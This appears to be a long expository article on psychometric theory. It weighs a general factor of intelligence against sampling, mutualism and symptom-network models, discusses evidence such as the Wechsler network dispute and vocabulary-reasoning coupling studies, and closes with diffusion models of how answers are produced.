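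With so many elements, the overlap between vocabulary and analogies will rarely differ by chance from its expected size by more than 50, and a difference that small changes the correlation by less than 0.01. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) states the general result that the model can come arbitrarily close to the correlations of a factor model, with a probability arbitrarily near 1. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived the theory after most intelligence researchers had ignored it for decades. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, explains how to fit the model to data and finds it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's.

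Tredoux objects that the elements are only general ability cut into pieces, because any of them can contribute to any test. Algebraically, he is partly right. The total of a person's 10,000 elements correlates with each test at that test's loading (√0.64 = 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for analogies, and so on). Among people with the same total, the tests are uncorrelated, apart from small chance effects of the draw. The total therefore has every property that F must have in the factor model. But it is a sum, like socioeconomic status. Two people can reach the same total with quite different elements, and nothing in either person makes the elements rise and fall together.

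Other objections are empirical. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should draw on few elements (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017, *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*). Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem almost the same task, yet they often correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tests correlate highly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas damage to shared elements should impair many. According to the 2017 article, these findings may not all be robust. Even so, it is hard to believe that a spatial puzzle is as likely to draw on vocabulary as on the ability to picture a shape.

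Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, drops that assumption. It divides mental processes into domain-specific ones, which serve only one type of material, such as words or shapes, and executive ones, which serve many types. Executive processes include keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, and tests from different domains overlap mainly in these. Repeating digits backwards relies more on executive processes than repeating them forwards, which would explain why the two tasks correlate less than one might expect.

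Suppose there are three executive processes. A verbal test uses the first and second, a numerical test the second and third, and a spatial test the first and third. If each score is the sum of two executive and two domain-specific processes, all independent and with the same variance, every pair of tests shares one process in four and correlates at 0.25, even though no process enters all three tests.

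This example simplifies Kovacs and Conway's theory by adding up processes from different domains. In their model, a person has to succeed on each kind of process that an item requires, and the probabilities multiply. If someone's executive processes are adequate for a spatial item with probability 0.6, and their spatial processes with probability 0.9, they solve it with probability 0.54. Perfect spatial processes would raise this only to 0.6. Executive processes thus act as a bottleneck on many kinds of tests.

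In this theory, g is formative, meaning that it is an index of the test scores rather than their cause. That claim holds only if different tests use different combinations of several executive processes. If nearly every test used the same process, such as working memory capacity, that process would effectively be a common cause of the scores.

### Abilities that help one another

Sampling theories explain the positive manifold by the composition of the tests. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) explains it by the way abilities develop. The paper compares abilities to the features of small lakes in an imagined survey, where lakes with cleaner water also have more species and more plants. A general factor of lake quality might explain these correlations, but an ecologist would also consider that the parts of an ecosystem affect each other.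 Cognitive abilities may also affect each other. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make short-term memory more efficient, and language and thinking also support each other.

The theory, called mutualism, borrows an equation from population biology. If xᵢ is a person's level on ability i, then it grows at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

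where the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit Kᵢ, which might depend on the size of some neural system. The constant aᵢ sets the pace. In the second term, Mᵢⱼ is the strength with which ability j supports the growth of ability i.

Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ gives the final level:

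xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

or, for all the abilities at once, x = (I − M)⁻¹K, where I is the identity matrix. A person's starting levels and growth rates have dropped out, so adult ability depends only on the limits and the couplings between abilities.

With two abilities and a coupling of m in both directions, the solution is

x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²) and x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁)/(1 − m²)

Each ability now depends on both limits. If the limits are independent across people and have the same variance, the variance of each ability is proportional to 1 + m² and their covariance to 2m, so the correlation is 2m/(1 + m²). For m = 0.3, that is 0.6/1.09, or 0.55. If both of a person's limits are 10, both abilities reach 14.3. Raising the first limit to 12 raises the first ability to 16.5 and the second to 14.9, even though the second limit is still 10. As m approaches 1, the levels grow without bound, which the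 ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction".

Much weaker couplings are enough if there are more abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, independent limits, and a coupling of 0.05 between every pair. The correlations were close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted the data well. Two abilities alone with this coupling would correlate at only 0.10. With 16, the equilibrium formula gives 0.51, because each limit also affects every ability indirectly through the others. The couplings did not have to be equal, and the positive manifold remained even when about a fifth of them were negative. When the coupling was 0.08 within four groups of abilities and 0.02 between groups, the data had four correlated factors with a general factor above them, as data from real intelligence tests often do.

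Differences between these simulated people come entirely from their limits. One person may do well on everything because their limit for memory is exceptionally high, another because their limit for language is, and a third because none of their limits is low. For the same reason, g could be highly heritable without any gene for general ability, if many unrelated genes each affected the limit of one ability.

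Van der Maas and colleagues ran a second simulation, with no couplings but with limits that correlated at 0.5, to represent the theory that g is real. The results were almost the same. A mutualism model in which all couplings are equal implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model in which all loadings are equal. But some mutualism models have no equivalent factor model, such as one in which the abilities form a ring and each supports only its neighbours.

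The model is very crude. It gives everyone the same couplings and leaves out teaching and practice. It also replaces one unobserved variable with many, because nobody has measured the limits. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that mutualism, sampling and g are not mutually exclusive. They think it is probably impossible to write a test that draws on only one ability, and implausible that abilities don't affect one another's growth.

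### Symptoms that bring on symptoms

The idea that one manifestation causes another is more familiar in psychiatry. In 2010 Angélique Cramer, Borsboom and others in Amsterdam proposed that mental disorders are networks of symptoms that affect each other, and Borsboom and Cramer developed the theory in a 2013 review. On this view, the symptoms of depression can occur together without an underlying depression that causes them. "Depression" is a name for the state in which many of the symptoms are active at once, and some would call it an emergent property of the network.

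In a later model by Cramer and colleagues, which van der Maas and colleagues describe, the probability p that a symptom is active today depends on which other symptoms were active at the previous time point:

log(p/(1 − p)) = −b + c Σⱼ MⱼXⱼ + S

Here Xⱼ is 1 if symptom j was active and 0 if not, and Mⱼ is the strength of its influence. A higher threshold b makes the symptom harder to activate, S is outside stress, and c scales all the connections together.

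Suppose that all thresholds are 2, c is 1, there is no stress, and each time step is one day. Insomnia affects fatigue with strength 2, fatigue affects loss of interest with strength 2, and there are no other connections. Fatigue then has a probability of 0.12 after a normal night and 0.50 after a sleepless one. The probability of loss of interest is 0.31 two days after a sleepless night (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.12) and 0.16 two days after a normal one. Insomnia and loss of interest are therefore correlated, though neither affects the other directly and they have no common cause.

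If the constant c is low, increasing stress adds symptoms gradually, but if it is high, the network can jump from few symptoms to many. It may stay there after the stress has gone, because the symptoms keep each other active. People would then seem to fall into two types, depressed and not depressed, although the connections between symptoms differ only in degree.

To estimate a network from data, researchers usually calculate the correlation between each pair of variables with all the others held constant. They draw a line, or edge, between two variables if this partial correlation is not zero. If influence runs only from insomnia to fatigue and from fatigue to loss of interest, there should be no edge between insomnia and loss of interest. *Exploratory graph analysis* (Golino and Epskamp, 2017) explains that when variables instead share a latent common cause, any two of them remain correlated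 however many of the others are held constant, so a factor appears in the network as a cluster in which every variable has an edge to every other. In the four-test example, all six partial correlations are positive, from 0.10 for arithmetic and puzzles to 0.40 for vocabulary and analogies.

A psychologist who favours network models could read those six numbers as the strengths of six direct influences, and nothing in the table would contradict this. Edges are ambiguous even in sparser networks. Mattsson, Hailikari and Parpala (2020), in *All Happy Emotions Are Alike but Every Unhappy Emotion Is Unhappy*, point out that an edge between A and B may mean that A causes B, that B causes A, or that a variable outside the network causes both. The edge may even reflect a logical relation, as when anyone who says they can walk a kilometre must also say that they can walk 100 metres.

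### From a network to a latent variable

For yes/no data, the resemblance between networks and latent variables is exact in some cases. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, start from the simplest network, in which every pair of symptoms has a connection of the same strength σ. Write xᵢ = +1 if symptom i is present and −1 if it is absent, and let s be the sum of all the x's. The probability of a whole pattern of symptoms is then proportional to

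exp(δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₙxₙ + ½σs²)

where δᵢ is the symptom's own tendency to be present. Because s² contains the product xᵢxⱼ for every pair, the last term makes patterns in which symptoms agree more probable. The formula comes from physics, where it describes atoms in a magnet that tend to point the same way. It is a special case of the Ising model, in which each pair can have a connection of its own.

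The proof uses an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac applied to this model. If θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then the average of exp(kθ) is exp(½k²). Setting k = s√σ gives

exp(½σs²) = average over θ of exp(s√σ θ)

The square has gone, and a new variable, θ, has appeared. Since s is a sum, the expression on the right is a product with one factor for each symptom:

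exp(s√σ θ) = exp(x₁√σ θ) × exp(x₂√σ θ) × … × exp(xₙ√σ θ)

No factor contains more than one symptom. Once θ is fixed, each symptom therefore depends only on θ and on its own δ, which is local independence. Scaling each factor so that the probabilities of "present" and "absent" add up to 1 gives

P(symptom i present | θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−2(√σ θ + δᵢ)))

This is the Rasch model, in which item i has difficulty −δᵢ/√σ and every item has the same discrimination, 2√σ. Symptoms with stronger network connections correspond to items with higher discrimination.

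With two symptoms, both δ's at 0 and σ = 0.5, the network implies that the symptoms agree in 73 percent of people. Two items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.41 imply the same percentage if θ has the right distribution. The scaling step changes how θ varies in the population, so the match is exact only for one distribution of θ, which is not the normal distribution that researchers usually assume.

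That distribution is easy to produce. If people's symptoms came from the network, we can multiply each person's s by √σ and add random noise from a standard normal distribution. The resulting number satisfies the Rasch model exactly, including local independence. But it cannot have caused the symptoms, because it was calculated from them.

If the connections differ in strength, one latent variable may not be enough. Kruis and Maris break the table of connections down into several weighted sums of the symptoms and give each sum that contributes its own θ, which produces an IRT model with several latent variables. If insomnia and loss of interest are each connected to fatigue but not to each other, this method needs two latent variables for three symptoms. So not every network is equivalent to a model with a single common cause, and a theory that allows only one severity dimension can still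 be wrong about such data.

*Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Molenaar had suggested a formal connection of this kind in 2003. It also covers later proofs, including one by Marsman and others (2018) that connects the equal-strength network to two extended versions of the Rasch model. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) concludes that the equivalence leads to a "strikingly different interpretation" of well-known latent variable models.

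Kruis and Maris add an interpretation in which symptoms correlate because they affect who gets into the sample, without sharing a cause or influencing each other. Suppose two unrelated symptoms each occur in half the population. If 1 percent of people with neither symptom go to a clinic, 2 percent of those with only one, and 20 percent of those with both, then 91 percent of patients with the first symptom will also have the second, compared with 67 percent of patients without the first. A researcher who studied only patients would find a positive correlation that does not exist in the population.

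Kruis and Maris argue that these are one model with three interpretations, "not three different models". They are right as far as the probabilities of the answers are concerned. Models that imply the same distribution fit any set of answers from a single occasion equally well, however large the sample. Kruis and Maris also suggest that the equivalence explains why latent variable models have fitted so well despite being implausible. But by the same argument, a network model could fit well because the symptoms have a common cause.

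A causal model also implies what would happen if someone intervened, and the interpretations imply different results. Suppose a sleeping pill cures a patient's insomnia and has no other direct effect. In the network above, the probability of fatigue the next day falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If insomnia and fatigue are both effects of depression, the pill doesn't change the depression, so the patient is as likely to be tired as before. Similarly, Mattsson and colleagues write that in a reflective model of anxiety, making someone feel more tense should have no effect on the anxiety itself.

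The theories of intelligence differ in the same way. Suppose training raises one ability by a point and keeps it there. Under mutualism with a coupling of 0.3, the other ability should rise by 0.3 points. Under Spearman's theory, it should not change unless the training has raised g. Under Thomson's theory, the effect depends on which elements the training has improved. If vocabulary draws on those elements, about half of them (49 percent) should also improve the score on analogies.

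## What evidence could tell a common cause from interacting parts?

Most of the evidence comes from people who took a set of tests once, without any training or treatment. If researchers could choose any factor model and any network, both could fit such data equally well. In practice, researchers who believe in a common cause propose one or a few factors, while those who believe in interacting parts propose a sparse network, in which many of the possible edges are missing. These models usually imply different correlations, so researchers can test which fits the data better.

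### The dispute over the Wechsler tests

The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale has 15 subtests, such as vocabulary, digit span and arithmetic. In 2019 Kees-Jan Kan, Han van der Maas and Stephen Levine reported that a network model fitted American data from the test better than factor models did. In *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019), Schmank, Goring and colleagues analysed the scores of 1,112 Hungarians. They measured fit with RMSEA, which expresses misfit per degree of freedom. Zero is perfect, and researchers usually call values up to 0.05 good. The RMSEA was 0.06 for a model with a general factor, g, above five narrower factors, and 0.02 for a network. They warned against comparing the two directly, because the factor model was fixed in advance by theory, while software chose the network's edges from the same data.

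Dennis McFarland believed that the earlier studies had fitted networks to partial correlations but factor models to ordinary ones. In *The Effects of Using Partial or Uncorrected Correlation Matrices* (2020), he therefore fitted both kinds of model to both kinds of correlation, using data from 1,000 Americans aged 20 to 54. With partial correlations, the misfit (chi-square) was 60 for the network and 478 for a model with g. With ordinary correlations, it was 1,080 for the network and 484 for the model with g. He concluded that networks do well only on partial correlations, which leave out most of what the tests share.

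In their reply to McFarland, *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models*, Kan, de Jonge and colleagues (2020) explain that a network's edges are partial correlations, but testing the network requires calculating the ordinary correlations they imply. Suppose that insomnia and fatigue have an edge of 0.45, as do fatigue and loss of interest, while insomnia and loss of interest have none. The implied ordinary correlations are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. McFarland had used standard software for factor models, which treats every edge as an ordinary correlation and every missing edge as a correlation of zero. In this example, it would compare zero with the observed correlation of 0.25 between insomnia and loss of interest and report a misfit, even though the network is correct.

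He also analyzed the partial correlations incorrectly. He entered them into one program and its output into another, though both programs expect ordinary correlations, so the resulting fit statistics are meaningless. His best-fitting factor model, with four general and four narrower factors, was not identified, meaning that many different sets of loadings fit the data equally well.

McFarland is also mistaken that partial correlations discard what the tests share. In *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, Waldorp and Marsman (2020) answer a similar claim about psychiatric symptoms. They point out that data from a one-factor model produce a network with every possible edge, whereas the network would have no edges if the claim were right.

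For a proper comparison, Kan and colleagues estimated a network from data on 1,800 Americans and removed the edges that were not significant at the 0.01 level. They then fitted the remaining edges to the data from the 1,112 Hungarians, re-estimating only their strengths. They compared this network with three factor models, including a bifactor model, in which each subtest loads directly on a general factor as well as on a narrower one.

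| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | RMSEA | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network from the American data | 130 | 52 | 0.037 | 37,190 |
| Bifactor | 263 | 75 | 0.048 | 37,267 |
| Four correlated factors | 369 | 82 | 0.056 | 37,324 |
| g above four factors | 377 | 84 | 0.056 | 37,317 |

The network has the lowest RMSEA, and since its edges came from another country's data, this result is much more convincing than the earlier ones. The BIC result is less clear. The BIC adds a penalty to the misfit for each estimated parameter, so lower is better, but the published values seem to penalise the models unequally. Fifteen subtests have 120 variances and covariances, so the g model, with 84 degrees of freedom, estimates 36 parameters, yet its BIC includes a penalty for 51. The BICs of the other two factor models also count 15 extra parameters, probably the subtest means, but the network's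 does not. If parameters are counted the same way for all four models, the network's lead over the g model shrinks from 127 points to 22, and the bifactor model beats the network by 28. The network still has the lowest AIC, which has a lighter penalty.

Kan and colleagues think the bifactor model may summarise the data but does not express g theory, so they would not count its success in favour of g. They take the network's fit as support for a network view of intelligence such as mutualism. But Schmank and colleagues, who include the founders of process overlap theory, consider the same kind of network compatible with that theory, in which tests correlate because they share processes. The network therefore cannot be evidence for one of these theories over the other. McFarland also doubted that performance on digit span directly causes performance on arithmetic, and it is hard to see how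 it could. If abilities help one another, the edges should connect abilities, but these edges connect subtests, which measure abilities only imperfectly.

Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling*, reanalysed McFarland's data from three age groups. The factor models had an RMSEA of 0.07, which is acceptable by looser standards, and the networks had an RMSEA of at most 0.03. In the largest group, however, the network estimated 88 parameters, while the model with g estimated only 34. They conclude that both kinds of model are adequate and that researchers should choose the one that matches their theory. That may be sensible advice for modelling, but if researchers choose a model because it matches their theory, its fit is weak evidence for that theory.

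### Partial correlations that one factor rules out

Overall fit depends on how many parameters each model has and how one penalises them. A more specific test would look for a pattern that one theory forbids. Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, prove that a one-factor model forbids several. If a single factor lies behind a set of indicators, and no loading is exactly 0, 1 or −1, then the partial correlation between two indicators, holding all the others constant, is

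λ₁λ₂(1 − K) / √((1 − λ₁²K)(1 − λ₂²K))

where K is the share of the factor's variance that the other indicators account for. To find K, add up λ²/(1 − λ²) over those other indicators and divide the total by one plus itself. For vocabulary and analogies in the four-test example, the others are arithmetic and puzzles, with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5. The total is 0.5625 + 0.3333 = 0.896, so K is 0.896/1.896, or 0.47. The partial correlation is 0.40, compared with an ordinary correlation of 0.56.

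Since K lies strictly between 0 and 1, the partial correlation always lies between zero and the ordinary correlation, so it cannot vanish, change sign or become stronger. In a sparse network, it can do all three. In the chain from insomnia to fatigue to loss of interest, the partial correlation between insomnia and loss of interest is zero. A single factor could reproduce this only if fatigue had a loading of exactly 1. Or suppose insomnia and overwork both cause fatigue, each correlates with it at 0.6, and they correlate with each other at 0.1. Among equally tired people, those who sleep well tend to be more overworked, and the partial correlation is (0.10 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = −0.41, which no set of loadings could produce.

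Kan and colleagues mention the partial correlation likelihood test as another way to compare the models. It counts how many partial correlations differ in sign from the ordinary correlations or are stronger than them. It ignores zeros, because in a finite sample a partial correlation is almost never exactly zero. Researchers fit a one-factor model and a sparse network to the data, simulate many samples from each, and check which set of samples more often contains the observed proportion of these differences. In simulations where a network had produced data on ten variables, the test correctly picked the network in 43 percent of cases with 200 people, 83 percent with 500 and 94 percent with 2,000. When a single factor had produced the data, it was right 80 to 90 percent of the time. With five variables the test is nearly useless, as it identified a true network in 61 percent of samples of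 2,000.

One application used 414 people's answers to a nine-question procrastination scale, which earlier factor analyses had found to measure one thing. The observed proportion of violations was about 12 times as probable under the network (0.246) as under the factor model (0.020). It was also more probable under the network than under a factor model with a separate factor for the reverse-worded questions.

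This is moderate evidence against a single cause of the answers about procrastination. It is weaker evidence for interaction, because models with several factors can also produce forbidden patterns if some questions depend on more than one factor. Finding no violations would be even less conclusive, because a network whose edges all have the same strength can imply the same correlations as a single factor.

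### Do vocabulary and reasoning speed up each other's growth?

Mutualism is a theory of development, so measurements at several ages should test it better than measurements at one. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a reasoning test in which they completed visual patterns. They tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. For each ability they estimated an equation of the form

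change in reasoning = constant + β × first reasoning score + γ × first vocabulary score + error

The self-feedback β is usually negative, because people who start high have less room to improve and lucky scores tend to fall the next time. The coupling γ shows whether people with larger vocabularies gain more in reasoning than others who started with the same reasoning score. Mutualism predicts a positive γ in both directions. Raymond Cattell's investment theory, in which people use reasoning to acquire knowledge, predicts only an effect of reasoning on vocabulary. The g model has no coupling, since both scores follow a general ability that changes over time.

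The mutualism model fitted almost perfectly, with a chi-square of 0.13 on 2 degrees of freedom, against 26 on 3 for investment theory and 30 on 3 for g. Kievit and colleagues predicted that coupling would be stronger in younger children. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) confirmed the ranking of the three models in 227 children and found larger couplings, although only the increase in the coupling from vocabulary to reasoning was statistically significant. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* (Griffiths, Kievit and Norbury, 2022) again found positive coupling, using different tests, including one in which children copied patterns with coloured blocks, and a sample that deliberately included many children with poor language.

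| Study | Ages | People | Vocabulary to gain in reasoning | Reasoning to gain in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kievit and colleagues, 2017 | 14–25 | 785 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Kievit and colleagues, 2019 | 6–8 | 227 | 0.33, 0.45 | 0.22, 0.28 |
| Griffiths and colleagues, 2022 | 7–13 | 501 | 0.22, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.29 |

The coefficients are standardised, and studies with three waves have one coefficient for each interval. The effects are modest. In the first study, vocabulary accounted for about 4 percent of the differences in reasoning gains, and reasoning for about 2 percent of the differences in vocabulary gains. Results for other pairs of abilities are mixed. Griffiths and colleagues describe a study in which reading and IQ supported each other's growth in typical readers, but reading did not support IQ growth in poor readers.

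γ can also be positive when neither ability influences the other. Suppose that nobody's abilities change between two occasions, that vocabulary and reasoning scores correlate at 0.5, and that a tenth of the variance in reasoning scores is error that differs from one occasion to the next. A person with a low reasoning score but a large vocabulary probably scored below their usual level on the reasoning test, and will tend to do better next time. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the equation gives β = −0.1/(1 − 0.5²) = −0.13 and γ = 0.1 × 0.5/(1 − 0.5²) = 0.07, which would wrongly suggest that vocabulary helps reasoning grow.

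The 2019 study corrected for measurement error with published reliabilities, and the results hardly changed, so the artefact is unlikely to explain all of the coupling. But those reliabilities measure how well the items of a test agree on a single occasion, so they miss errors that affect the whole test, such as those caused by a bad night's sleep.

Kievit and colleagues also simulated 1,000 samples from a g model, and their method correctly selected that model in 999 of them, so it could have favored g if their version of g had been true. But that version was very simple, with only two tests and no separate growth in specific skills. An outside cause could also produce coupling. A good school, for example, might give children larger vocabularies early on and better reasoning later. Kievit and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out g. They think general differences between children probably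 exist from an early age and that mutualism amplifies them.

### Changing one part and watching the others

Random assignment would rule out the good school as an explanation. Griffiths and colleagues recommend testing whether language programmes for children with language disorder also improve their other abilities, which they call a strong test of mutualism.

Such a trial would have to be very large. In their study, a vocabulary one standard deviation higher in Year 3 (around age eight) predicted a 0.22 standard deviation larger gain in reasoning by Year 6. If this link is entirely causal, a programme that raised vocabulary by 0.3 standard deviations would increase the gain in reasoning by only 0.066 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that, a simple trial would need about 3,600 children in each group. A small trial that found no effect on reasoning would therefore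 be only weak evidence that vocabulary does not affect it.

Another reason positive results are ambiguous is that a treatment may act directly on more than one indicator. A language programme may also teach children to concentrate, and a drug for insomnia may also lift mood directly. A common-cause theorist would also expect several indicators to improve at once after any treatment that changes the common cause.

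The sizes of the improvements are more informative. If a treatment acts on symptoms only by reducing depression severity, each symptom should improve in proportion to its loading. With the loadings from the study of cancer survivors (0.80 for fatigue and 0.59 for suicidality), a treatment that lowered severity by half a standard deviation should reduce fatigue by 0.40 standard deviations and suicidality by about 0.30. In a network, the effects depend instead on how strongly each symptom is connected to the ones the treatment changes directly.

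VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, developed a formal test of the claim that outside causes affect the indicators only through the latent variable, and that the latent variable, rather than any indicator, affects later outcomes. This claim has consequences for observed data, so the test can reject it even though the latent variable is unobserved. Rejection would not rule out a common cause, because depression could produce all of a patient's symptoms while a sleeping pill also acts directly on one of them, insomnia.

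### Models that allow both

A person's symptoms could have a common cause and also affect each other. *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (2016) acknowledges that even when one expects a network to explain most of the correlations, it may be implausible to assume that latent variables cause none of them. It describes two ways of combining network and latent variable models, which Sacha Epskamp, Mijke Rhemtulla and Borsboom developed in a 2017 article.

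In a residual network, the errors left after factors have accounted for part of the test scores form a network. If a strict time limit raises the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles from 0.30 to 0.50 in the four-test example, such a model can keep the original loadings and add a single edge between the two tests' errors. These errors have variances of 0.64 and 0.75, so the extra 0.20 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.20/√(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.29. One of the tetrad equations does not involve the altered correlation and must still hold, so the data could still contradict the model, although each further edge would make that less likely.

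A latent network keeps the factors but drops the g above them. Verbal ability, spatial ability, working memory and speed would each explain several Wechsler subtests, and edges would connect the four abilities. This answers McFarland's objection to edges between subtests, and he accepted that a network of latent variables was possible. The latent network is also closer to what mutualism claims. But four abilities have only six possible edges, and a network with all six is equivalent to the model with four correlated factors. To test the network idea, researchers would have to predict which edges are missing.

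Combined models alone also cannot show how much of a correlation comes from a common cause, because a network theorist can still attribute the factor's share to direct connections between the tests.

The evidence so far is mainly about intelligence. It counts against the simplest theory, in which g and a few narrower factors explain all the correlations and abilities do not affect each other's growth. It is much less useful for distinguishing mutualism from overlapping processes, or from a general ability combined with some mutual influence. The growth studies come closest to distinguishing these explanations because they test a prediction about change that does not follow from the simple g model, but they have not shown that raising one ability makes another grow.

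## Does it matter that the model leaves out how an answer is produced?

Nearly all the evidence on common causes and interacting parts consists of finished answers. Factor models, networks and IRT models take a person's scores as given and leave out the response process, the steps that lead from a question to an answer. For example, the two-parameter IRT model gives a person at θ = 1 a 73 percent chance of solving an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. On a set of such items with two options each, the model doesn't distinguish between a person who reaches 73 percent by knowing 46 percent of the answers and guessing the rest at random, and one who works through every item and makes a mistake in 27 percent of them.

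Critics compare such a model to a black box because its equation describes which answers go with which level of the attribute, but not how the attribute produces them. This is awkward for anyone who accepts the 2004 definition of validity, which requires the attribute to cause the scores. The psychometrician Robert Mislevy complained in 1993 that the dominant test theory applied twentieth-century statistics to nineteenth-century psychology.

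The objection would be weaker if a plausible theory of how people answer questions implied the IRT equation. Tuerlinckx and De Boeck (2005) proved in *Two interpretations of the discrimination parameter* that at least two such theories do. Van der Maas, Molenaar and colleagues (2011) then worked out in *Cognitive psychology meets psychometric theory* what the better known of these, the diffusion model, means for attitude and ability tests.

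### How evidence becomes an answer

Roger Ratcliff introduced the diffusion model in 1978 to explain quick choices between two options, such as whether a word was on a list the person had just studied. In this model, the person draws small, noisy pieces of evidence from the question and adds them to a running total, which rises with evidence for one answer and falls with evidence for the other. The upper boundary is at height a and the lower one is at zero, and the person gives the answer whose boundary the total reaches first.

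The drift rate v is the average speed at which the total rises. It is high if the evidence clearly favours the upper answer and the person processes it well, and negative if the evidence favours the lower answer. The distance a between the boundaries represents caution, because a person whose boundaries are farther apart collects more evidence before answering. Since the evidence is noisy, the same person may answer the same question differently on another occasion. If the model is right, a probability of 0.70 describes John himself and not just the people at his level.

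If the noise has a variance of 1 and the total starts at z, the probability of reaching the upper boundary first is

P(upper) = (exp(−2zv) − 1) / (exp(−2av) − 1)

A person with no initial preference starts halfway, at z = a/2. The numerator is then exp(−av) − 1, and the denominator factors into (exp(−av) − 1)(exp(−av) + 1). Cancelling gives

P(upper) = 1/(1 + exp(−av)) = exp(av)/(1 + exp(av))

Tuerlinckx and De Boeck let the drift rate depend on a person's position and the item's easiness, which amounts to setting v = θ − b. The formula then becomes 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), the two-parameter IRT model. The discrimination a, so far only a measure of how sharply an item separates people, is now the amount of evidence people require before answering the item.

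The diffusion model also predicts how long a decision takes on average, not counting the time needed to read the question and press a key:

mean decision time = (a/2v) × (exp(av) − 1)/(exp(av) + 1)

| Drift rate v | Caution a | Probability of upper answer | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.88 | 3.05 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 0.12 | 3.05 |

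The units of time are arbitrary. Doubling the caution makes the decision take more than three times as long and makes the answer agree with the direction of the drift more often.

### Why this suits attitudes but not abilities

Suppose the question is whether the state should ban fur farming, and the upper boundary stands for "yes". A drift rate of zero means the person leans neither way. Someone mildly against a ban has a drift rate of −0.5 and says "no" 73 percent of the time when answering quickly and 88 percent when answering carefully. We would expect this, because a careful answer should reflect the person's leaning better than a hasty one.

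In an ability test, the upper boundary stands for the correct answer, so a pupil whose ability is below the item's difficulty has a negative drift rate and is more likely to answer wrongly the more carefully they think. In the table, the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.27 to 0.12, and with even more careful thought it would fall almost to zero. But a pupil who knows nothing about a question with two options should be right half the time. A pupil who is wrong 88 percent of the time must have some reason to favor the wrong answer.

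Van der Maas and colleagues therefore conclude that, if people answer by a diffusion process, ordinary IRT models are appropriate for bipolar traits, such as being for or against something, but not for ability tests. This is surprising, as they note, because ability tests are the standard application of IRT.

Their remedy is the Q-diffusion model, where Q stands for quotient. It divides ability by difficulty instead of subtracting difficulty from ability, and both are positive, so the drift rate cannot be negative. Ability has a natural zero, where a person extracts no useful evidence from any item. For example, a child who has never learned any German has a German vocabulary of zero, and it cannot be lower. At zero ability, the probability of a correct answer is 0.5 on every two-choice item, however long the person thinks. A pupil with an ability of 1 has a drift rate of 0.5 on an item of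 difficulty 2 and 0.1 on an item of difficulty 10. Raising the pupil's caution from 2 to 4 raises the probability of success from 0.73 to 0.88 on the easier item and from 0.55 to 0.60 on the harder one.

Unlike ordinary IRT models, the Q-diffusion model needs no extra parameter to keep the probability of success from falling below the guessing rate. It also distinguishes between people who would get the same test score. A pupil with a drift rate of 0.5 and a caution of 2 solves 73 percent of items like these. A pupil with half the drift rate and twice the caution solves the same percentage but takes 3.70 units of time per decision instead of 0.92. The first pupil is more able, but one could not tell this from their answers alone.

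The model has implausible consequences of its own. Anyone with an ability above zero should be able to solve any item, given enough caution. That is reasonable for deciding whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, but people can't work out the meaning of a word they have never come across just by thinking longer. Some items also mislead people systematically. Many children think that 0.15 is larger than 0.2 because 15 is larger than 2, and they do much worse than chance on such questions, so a negative drift rate describes them quite accurately.

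### Spelling tests and wandering minds

Boehm, Marsman and colleagues (2021), in *An Attention-Based Diffusion Model for Psychometric Analyses*, doubt that the classic diffusion model suits tests. Ratcliff designed it for fast tasks with a single stage of processing, and it treats everything other than the decision as a fixed delay added at the end. But in a longer test, people's minds wander while they are deciding. In their model, a person receives at each moment evidence for one answer, evidence for the other, or no evidence because attention has lapsed. Frequent lapses therefore lower the drift rate. The noisiness of the evidence can vary from item to item, and they assume that caution is always proportional to it.

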